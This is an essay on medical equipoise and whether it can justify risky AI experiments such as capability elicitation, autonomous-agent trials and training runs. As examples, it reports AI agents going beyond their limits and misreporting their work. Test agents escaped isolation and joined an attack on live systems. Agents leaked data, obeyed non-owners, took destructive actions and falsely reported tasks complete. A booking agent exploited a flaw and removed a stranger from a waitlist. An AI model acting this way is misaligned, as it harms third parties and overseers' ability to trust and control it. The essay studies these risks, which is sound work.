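# What Level of Uncertainty Justifies Running a Potentially Dangerous AI Experiment

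## Equipoise and the kinds of AI experiment in question

In medical research ethics, equipoise means uncertainty about which of the options compared in an experiment is better. The usual view in medicine is that this uncertainty makes it permissible to assign people to either option. Doctors and philosophers have disputed the idea of equipoise for about fifty years. A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and research groups experiment on systems whose abilities they only partly know, and some of those experiments could hurt people who are not involved in them. Because the medical debate concerns patients and treatments, parts of it may not apply to AI.

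### The doctor's problem

A randomised trial compares treatments by assigning patients to them by chance. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to healthier patients, making it look better than it is. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that patients and staff don't know who got which treatment. According to *The ethics of clinical trials*, trials need both randomisation and blinding to rule out the most obvious ways investigators or patients could distort the result.

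But a doctor also has a duty of care, so each patient can expect the best known treatment for their condition. In *How to Resolve an Ethical Dilemma Concerning Randomized Clinical Trials*, Marquis describes a physician who has an opinion about which of two treatments in a trial is better. The physician must promote the patient's best medical interests, and so seems obliged to recommend the favoured treatment rather than let it be assigned at random. If every physician with an opinion reasoned this way, the trial would enrol hardly anyone, and nobody would find out whether the opinions were right.

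The argument from equipoise is meant to get round this problem. A doctor must not knowingly give a patient worse care than an available alternative would provide. When experts are unsure or disagree about which of two treatments is better, nobody knows that either is worse, so a doctor who assigns them at random does not knowingly give anyone worse care. London (2017), in *Equipoise in Research*, adds that the trial must also be able to resolve the uncertainty or at least narrow the disagreement, because otherwise patients go through it for very little gain.

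London's example is an intensive care trial that compared two instruments for helping doctors pass a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Some doctors had come to prefer the video laryngoscope, which shows the throat on a screen, to the older instrument, which gives only a direct view. A doctor with that preference might think it wrong to assign patients to the older instrument at random. London replies that competent doctors were already using both, and that if a patient may properly receive either one from a doctor who believes in it, a patient may also be assigned either one at random. The trial's results suggested that the video laryngoscope brought no better outcomes and perhaps more life-threatening complications, so the doctors who strongly preferred it may well have been wrong, and they needed the trial to find out.

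Equipoise means only that doctors do not knowingly give any patient the worse treatment. One of the two treatments may well be worse, and in an even split half the patients will get it, even though nobody could have told them so beforehand.

Medical teaching still presents the idea in this form. In *Evidence-based uncertainty*, Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026) imagine a 55-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who asks to join the trial of a new inhaled drug. She assumes that she will get the drug and that it will make her better. Her doctor has to explain that the trial exists because no one, including the doctor, yet knows whether the drug is better than the alternative.

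### Three kinds of AI experiment

**Capability elicitation** is testing the most an AI system can do, often with its safeguards removed and with extra tools or training. Asking a model (the trained core of an AI system) a single plain question shows little about its limits. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists techniques that can improve its performance, such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, taking the best of many attempts, or having several copies criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Testers can't try everything, so METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends doing some basic elicitation first and then judging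 which of the remaining failures a little more work would easily fix.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could break into a small online shop's website. She builds a copy of the site on an isolated computer, gives hacking tools to a version of the model that does not refuse such requests, and lets it try fifty times. She learns how often it gets in and by what route. If her test is too weak, she will report that the model is harmless when a patient criminal could use it to break in. A good test, however, requires her to build a system that can attack real websites, so safety depends on the isolation, which can fail. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got onto the internet, and about 700 of them, by the count in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems.

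**An autonomous-agent trial** is an experiment in which an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps in a real or realistic setting, without anyone approving each step. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and an email account. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes one such trial at a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent named Luna in charge of setting up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says the aim is to understand how AI models behave in situations that he expects to become common.

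The founders learned that the agent, Luna, was a forgetful and lenient boss, which would have surprised most people, especially those worried about a ruthless one. When one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The company had limited the harm a bad decision could do to the staff. Andon Labs itself employs them, on guaranteed pay, and it promised that no one's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, though it added "For now," as Fortune (2026) reported.

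A real shop can expose an AI agent to situations that a simulation would leave out, although a simulated shop is cheaper and hurts nobody. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an earlier trial run with Andon Labs, an agent based on the company's model Claude sold snacks and other goods to office staff. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a US law of 1958 forbids, and it offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. Colleagues stepped in both times. The designer of a simulation would probably not have thought to include the onion contract.

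In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with, and sometimes attacking, agents that had email accounts, file systems and the power to run commands. The agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who were not their owners and carried out destructive actions on the systems they ran on. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed that it was not. The researchers had chosen to take part, but agents can also harm people who have not. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a gym class. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking software and, without being asked, took another person off the waiting list. This happened in ordinary use, but an agent on trial can do the same to third parties, meaning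 people who could be harmed by an experiment but neither take part in it nor have agreed to it.

**A training run** is the process that creates or changes a model. The model gains its abilities from billions or trillions of examples, rather than having engineers write them in. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and alternate between training and testing until it meets their specifications. A training run is an experiment, even if the developer thinks of it as manufacturing, because the developer knows only some of the finished model's abilities and conduct beforehand and has to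 test it to find out more.

The office shop is an example here too. The agent gave unwise discounts, and early on staff goaded it into selling cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems were an unintended result of training the model to be helpful, which made it too eager to please customers. The tungsten sales lost a few hundred dollars or so, but the serious worry is that training could also produce a dangerous ability that nobody intended, and that the model would have it before anyone thought to test for it.

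### Risk and uncertainty about the risk

Some risks have known odds. A hospital that has placed thousands of breathing tubes can count how often the procedure went wrong and use that frequency to estimate the next patient's risk, even though nobody can foresee what will happen to that patient. Uncertainty about the odds is worse, because nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of harm is one in ten or one in a million.

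A calculation with made-up numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose each run of an experiment has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and everyone knows it. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if the first 99 runs go well, the hundredth is as dangerous as the first. Now suppose the experimenters think it equally likely that accidents are impossible and that each run has a 2% chance of one. The first run still has a 1% chance of an accident, averaged over the two cases, but the chance of at least one accident in 100 runs is now half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%. If all 100 runs go well, the experimenters should lower their probability for the dangerous case from 50% to about 12%, which puts the chance of an accident on the next run at about 0.2%.

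So experience can reduce uncertainty about the odds, but it doesn't change a risk whose odds are already known. This is a real argument for experimenting, but it has weaknesses. Experimenters learn by exposing somebody to the danger, which is tolerable for accidents that people can recover from but much less so for a disaster. The argument also assumes that the early runs resemble the later ones.

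That second assumption is shaky for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test record may be much weaker evidence of safety than an equally long clean record in real use. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A developer in that position has to make a decision without any record of how often the harm occurs.

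### Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the harm

An experimenter can be unsure what the experiment will find and what harm running it may do. Without the first kind of uncertainty, there is little reason to run the experiment. *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. The estimate of its effect had settled after 12 trials, and the other 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little scientific gain.

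In a simple trial of two treatments, the two uncertainties largely coincide. The main harm to a patient is getting the worse treatment, and the trial is run to find out which treatment is worse. If experts have no good ground for preferring either treatment, they have no good ground for thinking that either group of patients is worse off. Because of this overlap, equipoise can settle so much with a single test. The overlap is incomplete even in medicine. London has the ethics board judge separately whether the risks are reasonable given the value of the information, and a trial may include procedures that don't benefit the patient, such as an extra heart catheterisation to measure the result.

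In AI experiments, the same uncertainty that makes a test worth running can also make it dangerous. In the example of the tester and the copied web shop, the test is safe but pointless if everyone is sure that the model cannot break into anything. It is most informative when nobody knows what the model can do, but then her isolated computer has to contain a model of unknown skill. The people at risk also stand to lose more than they could gain. Unlike a patient in a trial, who may get the better treatment, the stranger on the gym's waiting list had nothing to gain.

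*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether a model has something like welfare, partly by exposing it to unpleasant conditions such as harsh criticism. The researchers were uncertain about both the answer and the risk, since the test itself might do harm if the model did have welfare. They considered removing the unpleasant conditions or stopping altogether, but went ahead because they thought the knowledge could protect many future AI systems from worse harm. There was no established standard for how much unpleasantness was tolerable, so they ran pilot tests. Mild criticism had no effect that they could distinguish from neutral conditions, and extreme language could make the model stop engaging. The choice to go ahead may have been right, but uncertainty about the answer could not justify it alone, because the same uncertainty was also the reason to worry about harm.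 The researchers also had to judge how bad the harm might be and what the knowledge was worth.

The office shop is the easier case because the extent of the possible harm was much less uncertain than the outcome. Nobody could predict what the agent would do, but Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface, so the agent had to check with a human before buying anything.

Applying equipoise to AI therefore raises three questions. The first is whose uncertainty counts. In medicine, the legal scholar Charles Fried looked to the individual investigator, while *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) proposed the expert community. The uncertainty of the people who might be harmed may also count. The second question is whether these people must be uncertain about the experiment's answer or about the harm it could do. The third is how much uncertainty is enough to permit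 an experiment, and how much should forbid one.

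## Whose uncertainty counts in medicine, and how evenly opinion must be divided

Charles Fried introduced the word "equipoise" to research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. His version, individual equipoise, follows from a strict view of the doctor's duty, which he described as "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health". London (2020) explains in *Equipoise* that Fried's doctor weighs the harms and benefits of each treatment, discounting each by its probability. The doctor must give the patient whichever treatment comes out ahead, and may assign treatment at random only if there is a tie.

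A made-up example shows how rare a tie would be. A doctor thinks that two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping a patient. If they work, the first would add 12 months of life and the second 10. On average, then, the first adds 9 months and the second 7.5, so the doctor must prescribe the first. Then a disappointing report lowers the doctor's estimate of the first drug's chance to 62.5%. Both drugs now add 7.5 months on average, and a trial may begin. One encouraging case the following week would break the tie and make the trial wrong again.

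### Freedman's argument for the expert community

In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that hardly any trial could meet this standard. A doctor's judgement draws on published data, experience with earlier patients, basic biology and perhaps a gut feeling. Fried's kind of equipoise requires all of these together to be exactly balanced between the treatments, so any small addition on one side ends it.

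Such additions are inevitable. Nobody proposes a trial of a new drug without some reason to think it promising, so the people who design the trial have probably lost their equipoise before the first patient enrols. If they haven't, they will lose it once the early results come in. The first pair of patients in a trial contributes as much to the statistical result as the last pair. Freedman concludes that a doctor who feels uneasy about recruiting when the trial is one pair short of significance should have felt just as uneasy after the first pair.

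A hunch would also be enough to upset the balance. Freedman points to a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients. Its investigators attributed much of the shortage to a lack of equipoise among the doctors enrolling patients.

This shows only that Fried's standard would stop most trials, and a defender of the standard could reply that most trials ought to stop. Freedman therefore needs another premise, that a private hunch carries no moral weight, and he draws it from the way the medical profession works. Doctors earn a licence by showing that they have learned what the profession has validated, not for "a superior capacity for guessing". A malpractice case compares what a doctor did with what other doctors do. Freedman argues that a doctor has no duty to act on a preference that would not convince competent colleagues.

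Under the standard of clinical equipoise, the uncertainty that matters is the medical profession's. A trial may start when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and when its design makes it reasonable to expect that the result will resolve the disagreement.

The premise about hunches is convincing for gut feelings. It is less convincing for a surgeon who has done an operation 800 times and has noticed something real that she can't yet prove. Malpractice law sets a minimum, and patients may reasonably hope for more than the minimum from a doctor they chose for her judgement. Freedman goes some way to meet this. If the doctor's preference is a decided one and rests on more than a hunch, he thinks she may be obliged to tell the patient about it, and the patient may then decline to take part. (He also takes it for granted that a researcher owes participants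 a doctor's duty, which some critics deny.)

London describes a case that provides a better argument for the community standard. Half the experts are sure that treatment A is best for a disease, and the other half are sure that B is. No individual is uncertain, so on Fried's view nobody may run a trial. Patients still get A or B depending on where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call that night. Forbidding the trial helps none of them, and nobody learns which half of the experts is wrong.

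London also points out that Fried's standard allows worthless trials. If good evidence shows that two treatments are equally effective, every doctor who has read it is perfectly balanced between them. The standard would then let a trial start and run to the end, even though it would only confirm what those doctors already knew.

### What a confident investigator may do

Freedman's standard lets a doctor run a trial while being sure how it will come out. He imagines an ethics committee asking the investigators whether they would want treatment B for themselves or their families if they fell ill, and the investigators saying yes. Freedman would still allow the trial, provided the investigators recognise that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer A, though many people would think their answer should stop it. The investigators can tell the patient that they favour B, that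 other experts don't, and that the patient could just as easily have come to a doctor with the opposite view.

They may also continue the trial while early results favour B, as long as those results are too weak to change other clinicians' minds. They have to stop once they believe that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still prefer A.

Freedman thinks investigators cannot escape the problem by staying ignorant. In many trials, only an independent committee sees the interim results, which protects the trial from bias. But a doctor has a duty to find out anything relevant to a patient's treatment, and Freedman compares agreeing not to look at the results with failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. Under clinical equipoise, investigators don't need to stay ignorant, because they may keep recruiting patients after seeing the early results.

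### The doctor at the bedside

The doctor who enrols a patient in a trial is often not the one who designed it. In 1961, Sackett, a Canadian physician, was working on a Chicago charity ward when a single mother of three came in very ill with pneumonia. A protocol required him to enter her in a trial that compared a new synthetic penicillin with the standard one, penicillin G, and she agreed at once. He was certain that she needed penicillin G, so he blocked the nurse's view and injected the patient with both drugs. He confessed to this in 2000, by which time he had played a part in more than 200 randomised trials.

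The young doctor thought that giving penicillin G was right for his patient but undermined the trial. If other young doctors did the same, everyone in the trial got penicillin G, and the synthetic drug would have looked as good as the standard one even if it had no effect.

Sackett's remedy was the "uncertainty principle", which the trial specialists Peto and Baigent had set out in *Trials* (1998). A patient may enter a trial only if the responsible doctor is "substantially uncertain" which treatment would suit that patient best. If either the doctor or the patient is reasonably certain, for any medical or non-medical reason, that one of the treatments would be inappropriate, the patient stays out. Under this rule, Sackett's patient would have stayed out. The trial could have recruited a replacement by running a little longer, and its result would have remained valid.

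The uncertainty principle still relies on the individual doctor's uncertainty, as Fried did, but doesn't require exact balance. Suppose a doctor's best guess is that a drug saves three lives in every hundred patients, though she wouldn't be surprised if it saved ten or caused four extra deaths. Fried would have her act on her preference for the drug. Under the uncertainty principle, she may enrol patients in a trial because she thinks the drug might have no benefit or even do harm. Sackett complained that equipoise treats a hunch as a single number and ignores how unsure people are of it. That is a fair criticism of Fried, but not of Freedman, who doesn't object to strong hunches.

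Nobody can check whether a doctor has followed the principle, because only she knows how uncertain she is, and she decides whether that counts as "substantially" uncertain. A badly informed doctor who feels unsure about a settled question therefore breaks no rule by enrolling patients. The principle would also wrongly prevent a trial in London's case of the two confident camps, since none of those doctors could enrol anyone.

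One response is to require both kinds of uncertainty. *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* (Schwab, 2004) briefly describes such a proposal by Paul Miller and Charles Weijer. An ethics committee first checks that the profession is divided, and then each doctor decides whether the trial suits each patient. Schwab doubts that this helps, because the doctor's judgement rests on the same grounds that made Fried's version unreliable. According to London, Miller and Weijer answer that a doctor should hold a patient back only if joining would be medically irresponsible, on evidence that ought to convince colleagues. London replies that in a badly polarised profession each camp may think the other's treatment irresponsible, so the committee could approve a trial that no doctor could offer to a patient.

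### The patient's own uncertainty

Schwab also asks why patients have no say in whether equipoise exists, even though the trial takes place on their bodies. The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued in the 1980s that they should have one. For example, throat cancer might be treated with an operation that gives a slightly better chance of survival but takes away the patient's voice, or with radiotherapy, which spares it. A surgeon who thinks mainly of survival prefers the operation, but a patient who sings in a choir may be torn. On Schafer's view, her indecision restores the equipoise that the surgeon lacks, and the surgeon may enrol her if she consents.

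Freedman rejects this. He argues that a competent doctor's judgement already takes account of the particular patient and the quality of life she can expect, so a doctor who still thinks one treatment inferior is wrong to offer it, even to someone who would accept. This seems too quick, because if the surgeon has considered what singing means to her, the surgeon's judgement should reflect how torn she is, and if it doesn't, it has left something out. Freedman makes a stronger point when he says that Schafer's approach works only for treatments whose differing side effects are already known. A patient can be the authority on how much her voice matters to her, but her uncertainty about whether an untested drug works is not evidence about the drug.

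The uncertainty principle gives patients a smaller role, which is easier to defend. A patient who is certain which treatment is better is not enrolled, but patients' uncertainty can't justify running the trial.

### How lopsided opinion may be

Freedman asked for disagreement among experts but did not say how much. Opinion seldom divides exactly in half, and there is usually a lone dissenter. In *At what level of collective equipoise does a clinical trial become ethical?* (1991), Johnson, Lilford and Brazier looked for the limit by surveying people who might one day be patients in a trial. They described hypothetical trials to people from a broad range of social groups and regions in the UK, according to the summary in *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases*. Each person imagined voting on an ethics committee and stated how divided the experts would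 have to be for the trial to go ahead.

Half of the respondents considered a trial unethical once expert opinion was split more unevenly than 70 to 30. Fewer than 3% thought a trial was morally justifiable when the split went beyond 80 to 20.

Johnson and colleagues recommended a working limit of 80 to 20, the point at which almost all support for a trial in the survey had disappeared. This limit would allow a trial at a split of 75 to 25, although more than half of the people surveyed would have voted against it. A committee that wanted most potential patients on its side would have to set the limit at about 70 to 30.

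Either figure tells us what people would tolerate, which is worth knowing, since a trial needs them to volunteer. It doesn't follow that they are right. A headcount also leaves out what is at stake. If 70 doctors in 100 prefer one cream for a rash, a patient who gets the other cream has little to complain of, but the same split over two heart operations could mean deaths. (A 70 to 30 split over whether an AI experiment could end in catastrophe would be different again, because there one side expects the harm to come from running the experiment at all.)

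### The shape of expert opinion

A headcount also leaves out how strongly each expert holds their view. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, suggest charting each expert's confidence, from 0 to 100%, that treatment A is better than B. An expert at 50% has no preference, and one below 50% favours B. The chart can vary in spread (how far apart the experts are), modality (whether they form one cluster or several) and skew (whether a few of them sit far out on one side).

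Here are two invented panels of ten experts with the same average.

| | Panel one | Panel two |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that A is better (%) | 38, 39, 39, 40, 40, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42 | 20, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 30, 70, 75, 80 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |
| Spread | 38 to 42 | 20 to 80 |
| Modality | one cluster, at 40 | two clusters, near 25 and 75 |
| Skew | none | three experts far out on A's side |
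| Experts who favour A | none | three |

In panel one the average estimate is close to 50%, but all ten experts favour B, so a trial would give half its patients a treatment that no expert prefers. In panel two most experts are more firmly against A, but a trial could be ethical because three experts think A is clearly better. London and colleagues require at least a "reasonable minority" of informed and conscientious experts on each side of 50%. A rule based on the average would not distinguish the two panels. *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* gives an example of such a rule, which might allow recruitment while the average estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Both panels would just pass.

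The distribution of expert opinion also affects whether a trial is worth running. If all the experts are close to 50%, they may have good evidence that the treatments are equivalent, in which case a trial would teach them nothing. Or they may know too little to have a view, in which case laboratory work would be cheaper and put fewer patients at risk. If the experts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the science is probably immature, and a single trial is unlikely to bring them to agreement.

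When doctors are split into two camps, there is a good case for a trial, but by then they may be hard to persuade. London and colleagues describe tolbutamide, which many doctors were prescribing for early diabetes. In 1970 a well-run randomised trial reported that the drug was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors were not persuaded, having spent years building theories around it. An earlier trial, when only a few doctors were committed to the drug, might have avoided a long controversy.

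For this reason London and colleagues think the best time for a large trial is when opinion is skewed, with most experts mildly in favour of the standard treatment and a few early enthusiasts for the new one. They believe opinion on vemurafenib, a drug for advanced melanoma, was probably divided this way at first. Dacarbazine, the standard drug, was hard on patients and lengthened survival only a little, and a few specialists expected much more from a drug that targeted a particular mutation in the tumour. A trial at this stage quickly persuades the other experts if the enthusiasts are right, and keeps the enthusiasts from gaining a following if they are wrong. By the time opinion was evenly split, about half the profession would have given up the standard treatment without a proper test of the new one.

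This makes the idea of clinical equipoise much clearer, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. London and colleagues say they have not settled how many experts must be on each side, or whether a few very confident experts can outweigh many less confident ones. The scale also measures only how sure an expert is that A is better, not how much better, so an expert who is nearly certain of a small benefit can be placed at the same point as one who expects a cure.

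### Whether the uncertainty was real

Experts may say they are divided when they privately know which treatment is better. One way to check is to look at trial results. If experts could usually tell beforehand that a new treatment was better, new treatments would prove better in most trials.

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) did this check for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. Counting only published trials would make new treatments look too successful, because researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished. So the reviewers used only complete series of trials, registered at or before the start, whether or not the results were published. They found four such series, with 743 trials and 297,744 patients, mostly in cancer.

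New treatments were better slightly more than half the time, but few were much better. On average, they lowered the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by about 9% and the rate of death by about 5%. The results clustered fairly symmetrically around no difference, a pattern that had not changed in half a century.

The reviewers take this as a sign that the uncertainty was genuine, and it is good evidence of that for the trials as a group, but not for any single trial. If experts had been sure of success in half the trials and sure of failure in the other half, the total would look the same. That extreme case is unlikely, because few funders pay for a trial that everyone expects to fail. But some of the 743 trials could easily have been foregone conclusions. To find them, someone would have to ask experts for a forecast before each trial and compare it with the result.

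All four series were also publicly funded, and together they make up less than 1% of all randomised trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials that included commercial ones. New treatments won 56% of the trials sponsored by governments and non-profit organisations, and 74% of those with a commercial sponsor. Someone who knew only that a company was paying could therefore have predicted the winner about three times in four. Part of the gap may exist because companies didn't publish their failures, which would not bear on equipoise. Companies may also have tested their drugs against weak rivals, in which case the people who designed the trials had a good idea which treatment would win. The published results alone can't separate these explanations.

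### Who counts as an expert

Everything so far assumes that we know whom to ask. Freedman uses the example of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters put political pressure on researchers to test it. He says that a trial would be unethical because the remedy has no support among expert clinicians. His answer depends on not counting Laetrile's supporters as experts, which is reasonable here. But if the only test of expertise is agreement with the mainstream, no dispute with the mainstream counts as a disagreement among experts, even when the mainstream is wrong.

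Ordinary specialisation raises the same problem. Medical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs, and radiation oncologists may each favour their own approach to a particular cancer. Whoever picks the panel can therefore determine whether a trial passes Freedman's test. A panel with ten of each could divide 50 to 50, but a panel of only one kind could be unanimous, and the trial would then be unethical by that test.

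Objections about equipoise can also stop a government-backed trial. The US Department of Health and Human Services was planning a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau until ethical objections halted it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, these objections centred on equipoise and made the concept important for health reporters in 2026.

Real experts can be out of date, too. Suppose that good trials have shown B to be better, but 60 doctors in 100 haven't read them and still prefer A. That 60–40 split is well within Johnson's limits, but a new trial would give half its patients a treatment known to be worse. If instead 95 doctors in 100 prefer A and the other five have seen promising new data on B, a headcount would show too little disagreement for a trial, even though only those five have seen all the evidence.

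"Experts disagree" can mean that they do disagree or that they would if they were properly informed. Freedman's wording fits both. He refers to a dispute that exists or may soon exist, and he has investigators ask what an open-minded clinician would think of results that no outsider has seen. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* takes the hypothetical reading. An ethics committee studies the protocol and the literature, consults independent experts if necessary, and asks whether practitioners would disagree if the evidence were widely known. On this reading, there is no equipoise in the example of the 60 doctors, because they would change their minds if they read the trials, but the new data might divide the 95 doctors in the other example.

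Critics object that clinical equipoise, read this way, would forbid a great many useful trials, which was Freedman's own complaint against Fried. Experts who knew all the evidence would probably agree sooner than real experts do. If early data favour a new drug, most fully informed experts may already lean towards it before the trial begins, and more will with each batch of results.

The hypothetical test can be partly defended because people who have read the same evidence don't always draw the same conclusion. The doctors who rejected the tolbutamide trial, for example, knew its result. An expert who cares most about a rare, deadly side effect will want more data than one who cares about average survival, and both can be well informed. So the hypothetical test would forbid more trials than a simple headcount in some fields, but far fewer than Fried's test, which a single encouraging case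 can upset. However, the ethics committee would have to guess at opinions that most of the experts haven't formed yet.

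## Objections to equipoise and the tests proposed in its place

Freedman's critics so far have mostly argued about how to apply equipoise. Others think it is the wrong test or an incomplete one, and some of them have proposed tests that an ethics committee could use instead.

### Research is not treatment

The best-known objection comes from Miller and Brody, in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003). They argue that the ethics of research and the ethics of treatment are fundamentally different, because a doctor tries to help her current patient while an investigator tries to learn something that will help later patients. They think Freedman was wrong to hold the investigator to the doctor's standard.

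*Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) argues that equipoise conflates the principle that a trial needs a question nobody can yet answer with the principle that no patient may receive a treatment known to be inferior. Everyone accepts the need for an open question, and people then accept the ban on inferior treatment too, although it doesn't follow from that need.

Miller and Brody's example is a new drug for depression that did well in an early study. Nobody knows whether it would beat a placebo (a dummy pill) in a blinded trial. But effective antidepressants already exist, so patients on placebo would get an inferior treatment, and equipoise forbids the trial. They reject the answer that doctors only need to know whether the new drug is as good as the old ones, because depression comes and goes and many patients improve on a placebo. If the old and new drugs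 did equally well, it would still be unclear whether either had worked.

They also think a trial doctor behaves strangely for a doctor. If your doctor tossed a coin to choose your pills and then didn't know which ones she had given you, you would look for another doctor, even if both kinds of pill were acceptable. Treating patients means judging what suits each one. So investigators can't both have a doctor's duty and be allowed to randomise.

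London has the best reply, which is to keep the rule but stop basing it on the doctor's duty. Economists and psychologists also run randomised trials that put people at risk, and whether a trial is right should depend on what it does to the participants, not on whether the person in charge has a medical degree. London argues that everyone has a basic interest in the health and freedom they need to form and pursue a plan for their life. Serious illness threatens that interest. A sick participant is the equal of the future patients who will benefit from the study, so researchers may not knowingly give her worse care than she could get elsewhere, whether or not any of them is her doctor.

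This is a firmer basis than Freedman's, but it protects participants less. London would allow a trial of a baldness remedy against a placebo even though effective treatments exist, because going bald doesn't threaten a basic interest. For mild conditions, his test therefore allows most of what Miller and Brody wanted, but it would not allow a trial that left major depression untreated for six weeks.

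The line between research and treatment has also become harder to draw since 2003. In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) point out that leading cancer organisations now want doctors to consider trials when they choose a patient's treatment. A patient whose oncologist suggests a trial as the next step in her care can hardly be expected to see it as separate from treatment.

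### A duty for the committee and a duty for the doctor

Paul Miller (not the Miller of Miller and Brody) and Charles Weijer argue in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) that both kinds of uncertainty are needed. A review board can use Freedman's version to decide whether society should approve a trial, and a doctor can use Fried's to decide whether she may offer it to her patient. The board never meets individual patients, and a trial that is fine for most people with a disease can be wrong for a woman who also has a weak heart.

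Under Miller and Weijer's softened rule, a doctor should keep a patient out of a trial only on evidence that ought to convince her colleagues. London argues that this rule faces a dilemma. If it demands less than the doctor owes her patient, it doesn't solve the problem Miller and Weijer set out to solve. If it demands just as much, it has the same problems as Fried's view.

They could answer that the duty was never as strict as Fried supposed. If Freedman was right that doctors need not act on a preference that would fail to convince competent colleagues, the softened rule is the doctor's actual duty. London's other point is harder to answer. Experts can disagree about a single patient as well as about a disease. A committee can ask whether anyone in either camp would recommend that camp's drug for the woman with the weak heart, and exclude her if nobody would. The statistician Joseph Kadane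 built decision models of several experts and used them to determine which treatments each participant could receive. With a check like that, requiring the enrolling doctor to be personally uncertain adds little.

### Belief and action

The same check deals with an objection from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. She argued that equipoise is about what experts believe, while a doctor has to decide what to do, and the right decision can depend on more than what is most likely true. Suppose a patient tests positive for a rare infection, but the test is wrong so often that the doctor thinks there is only a 10% chance he has it. The infection kills half of those who go untreated, and the antibiotic is cheap and almost harmless. The doctor should prescribe it even though she believes he is probably healthy.

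Experts might not know which of two drugs works better in general, while one drug has a side effect that a particular patient has good reason to fear. The experts' uncertainty doesn't make it reasonable to assign her a drug at random in a trial.

Hellman is right about the difference, but it affects only how the question should be worded. In London's version of equipoise, experts say which treatment they would recommend for this patient, so they have already weighed how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. If they still disagree, equipoise holds in the sense that matters to Hellman.

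### When the evidence starts to lean

The philosopher Fred Gifford raises a stronger objection. Choosing a treatment for one patient today requires much weaker evidence than changing the treatment of thousands. Equipoise ends once a trial has the weaker evidence, but the trial has to continue until there is enough to change the treatment of thousands.

The ethicist Veatch gives a numerical example in which one treatment leads partway through a trial with a p-value of 0.06. If the treatments were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 6% of the time. The usual convention requires 5% or less, so the question is still open. Yet a doctor who had no preference beforehand and must choose today should choose the leading treatment. It has about a 97% chance of being the better one, on a simple calculation that treats every size of effect as equally likely at the start.

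Freedman would let the trial go on as long as some open-minded clinicians still favoured the other treatment. Gifford replies that this helps only if the experts' views differed widely at the start. If they all held the same background views and were evenly balanced between the treatments, results from the first few patients would persuade them all at once, and the trial would have to stop on evidence that no drug regulator would consider. Experts who shared a bias might also agree too soon on the wrong treatment. The purpose of a trial is to get the right answer, so agreement among experts is valuable only if they agree on the right answer.

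London responds with what looks like the hardest case for equipoise, a trial that changes the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in. If treatment A does slightly better among the early patients, the next patient gets a slightly higher chance of A. Critics object that it is then wrong to give anyone B. London suggests thinking of the trial as a small health system in which each patient sees an expert drawn at random. As evidence accumulates, some experts switch to A and others stay with B, so the proportions change gradually, and each patient still gets a treatment that some well-informed expert would recommend. Stopping the trial at the first sign that A is better would leave doctors outside it as divided as before.

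This argument works as long as informed experts disagree. It doesn't cover any period after they have all come to favor treatment A but before the evidence is good enough to approve it. Patients who join the trial during such a period do slightly worse, on average, than if they simply took A, for the benefit of other people. It would be more honest to admit this and ask whether the loss is small enough.

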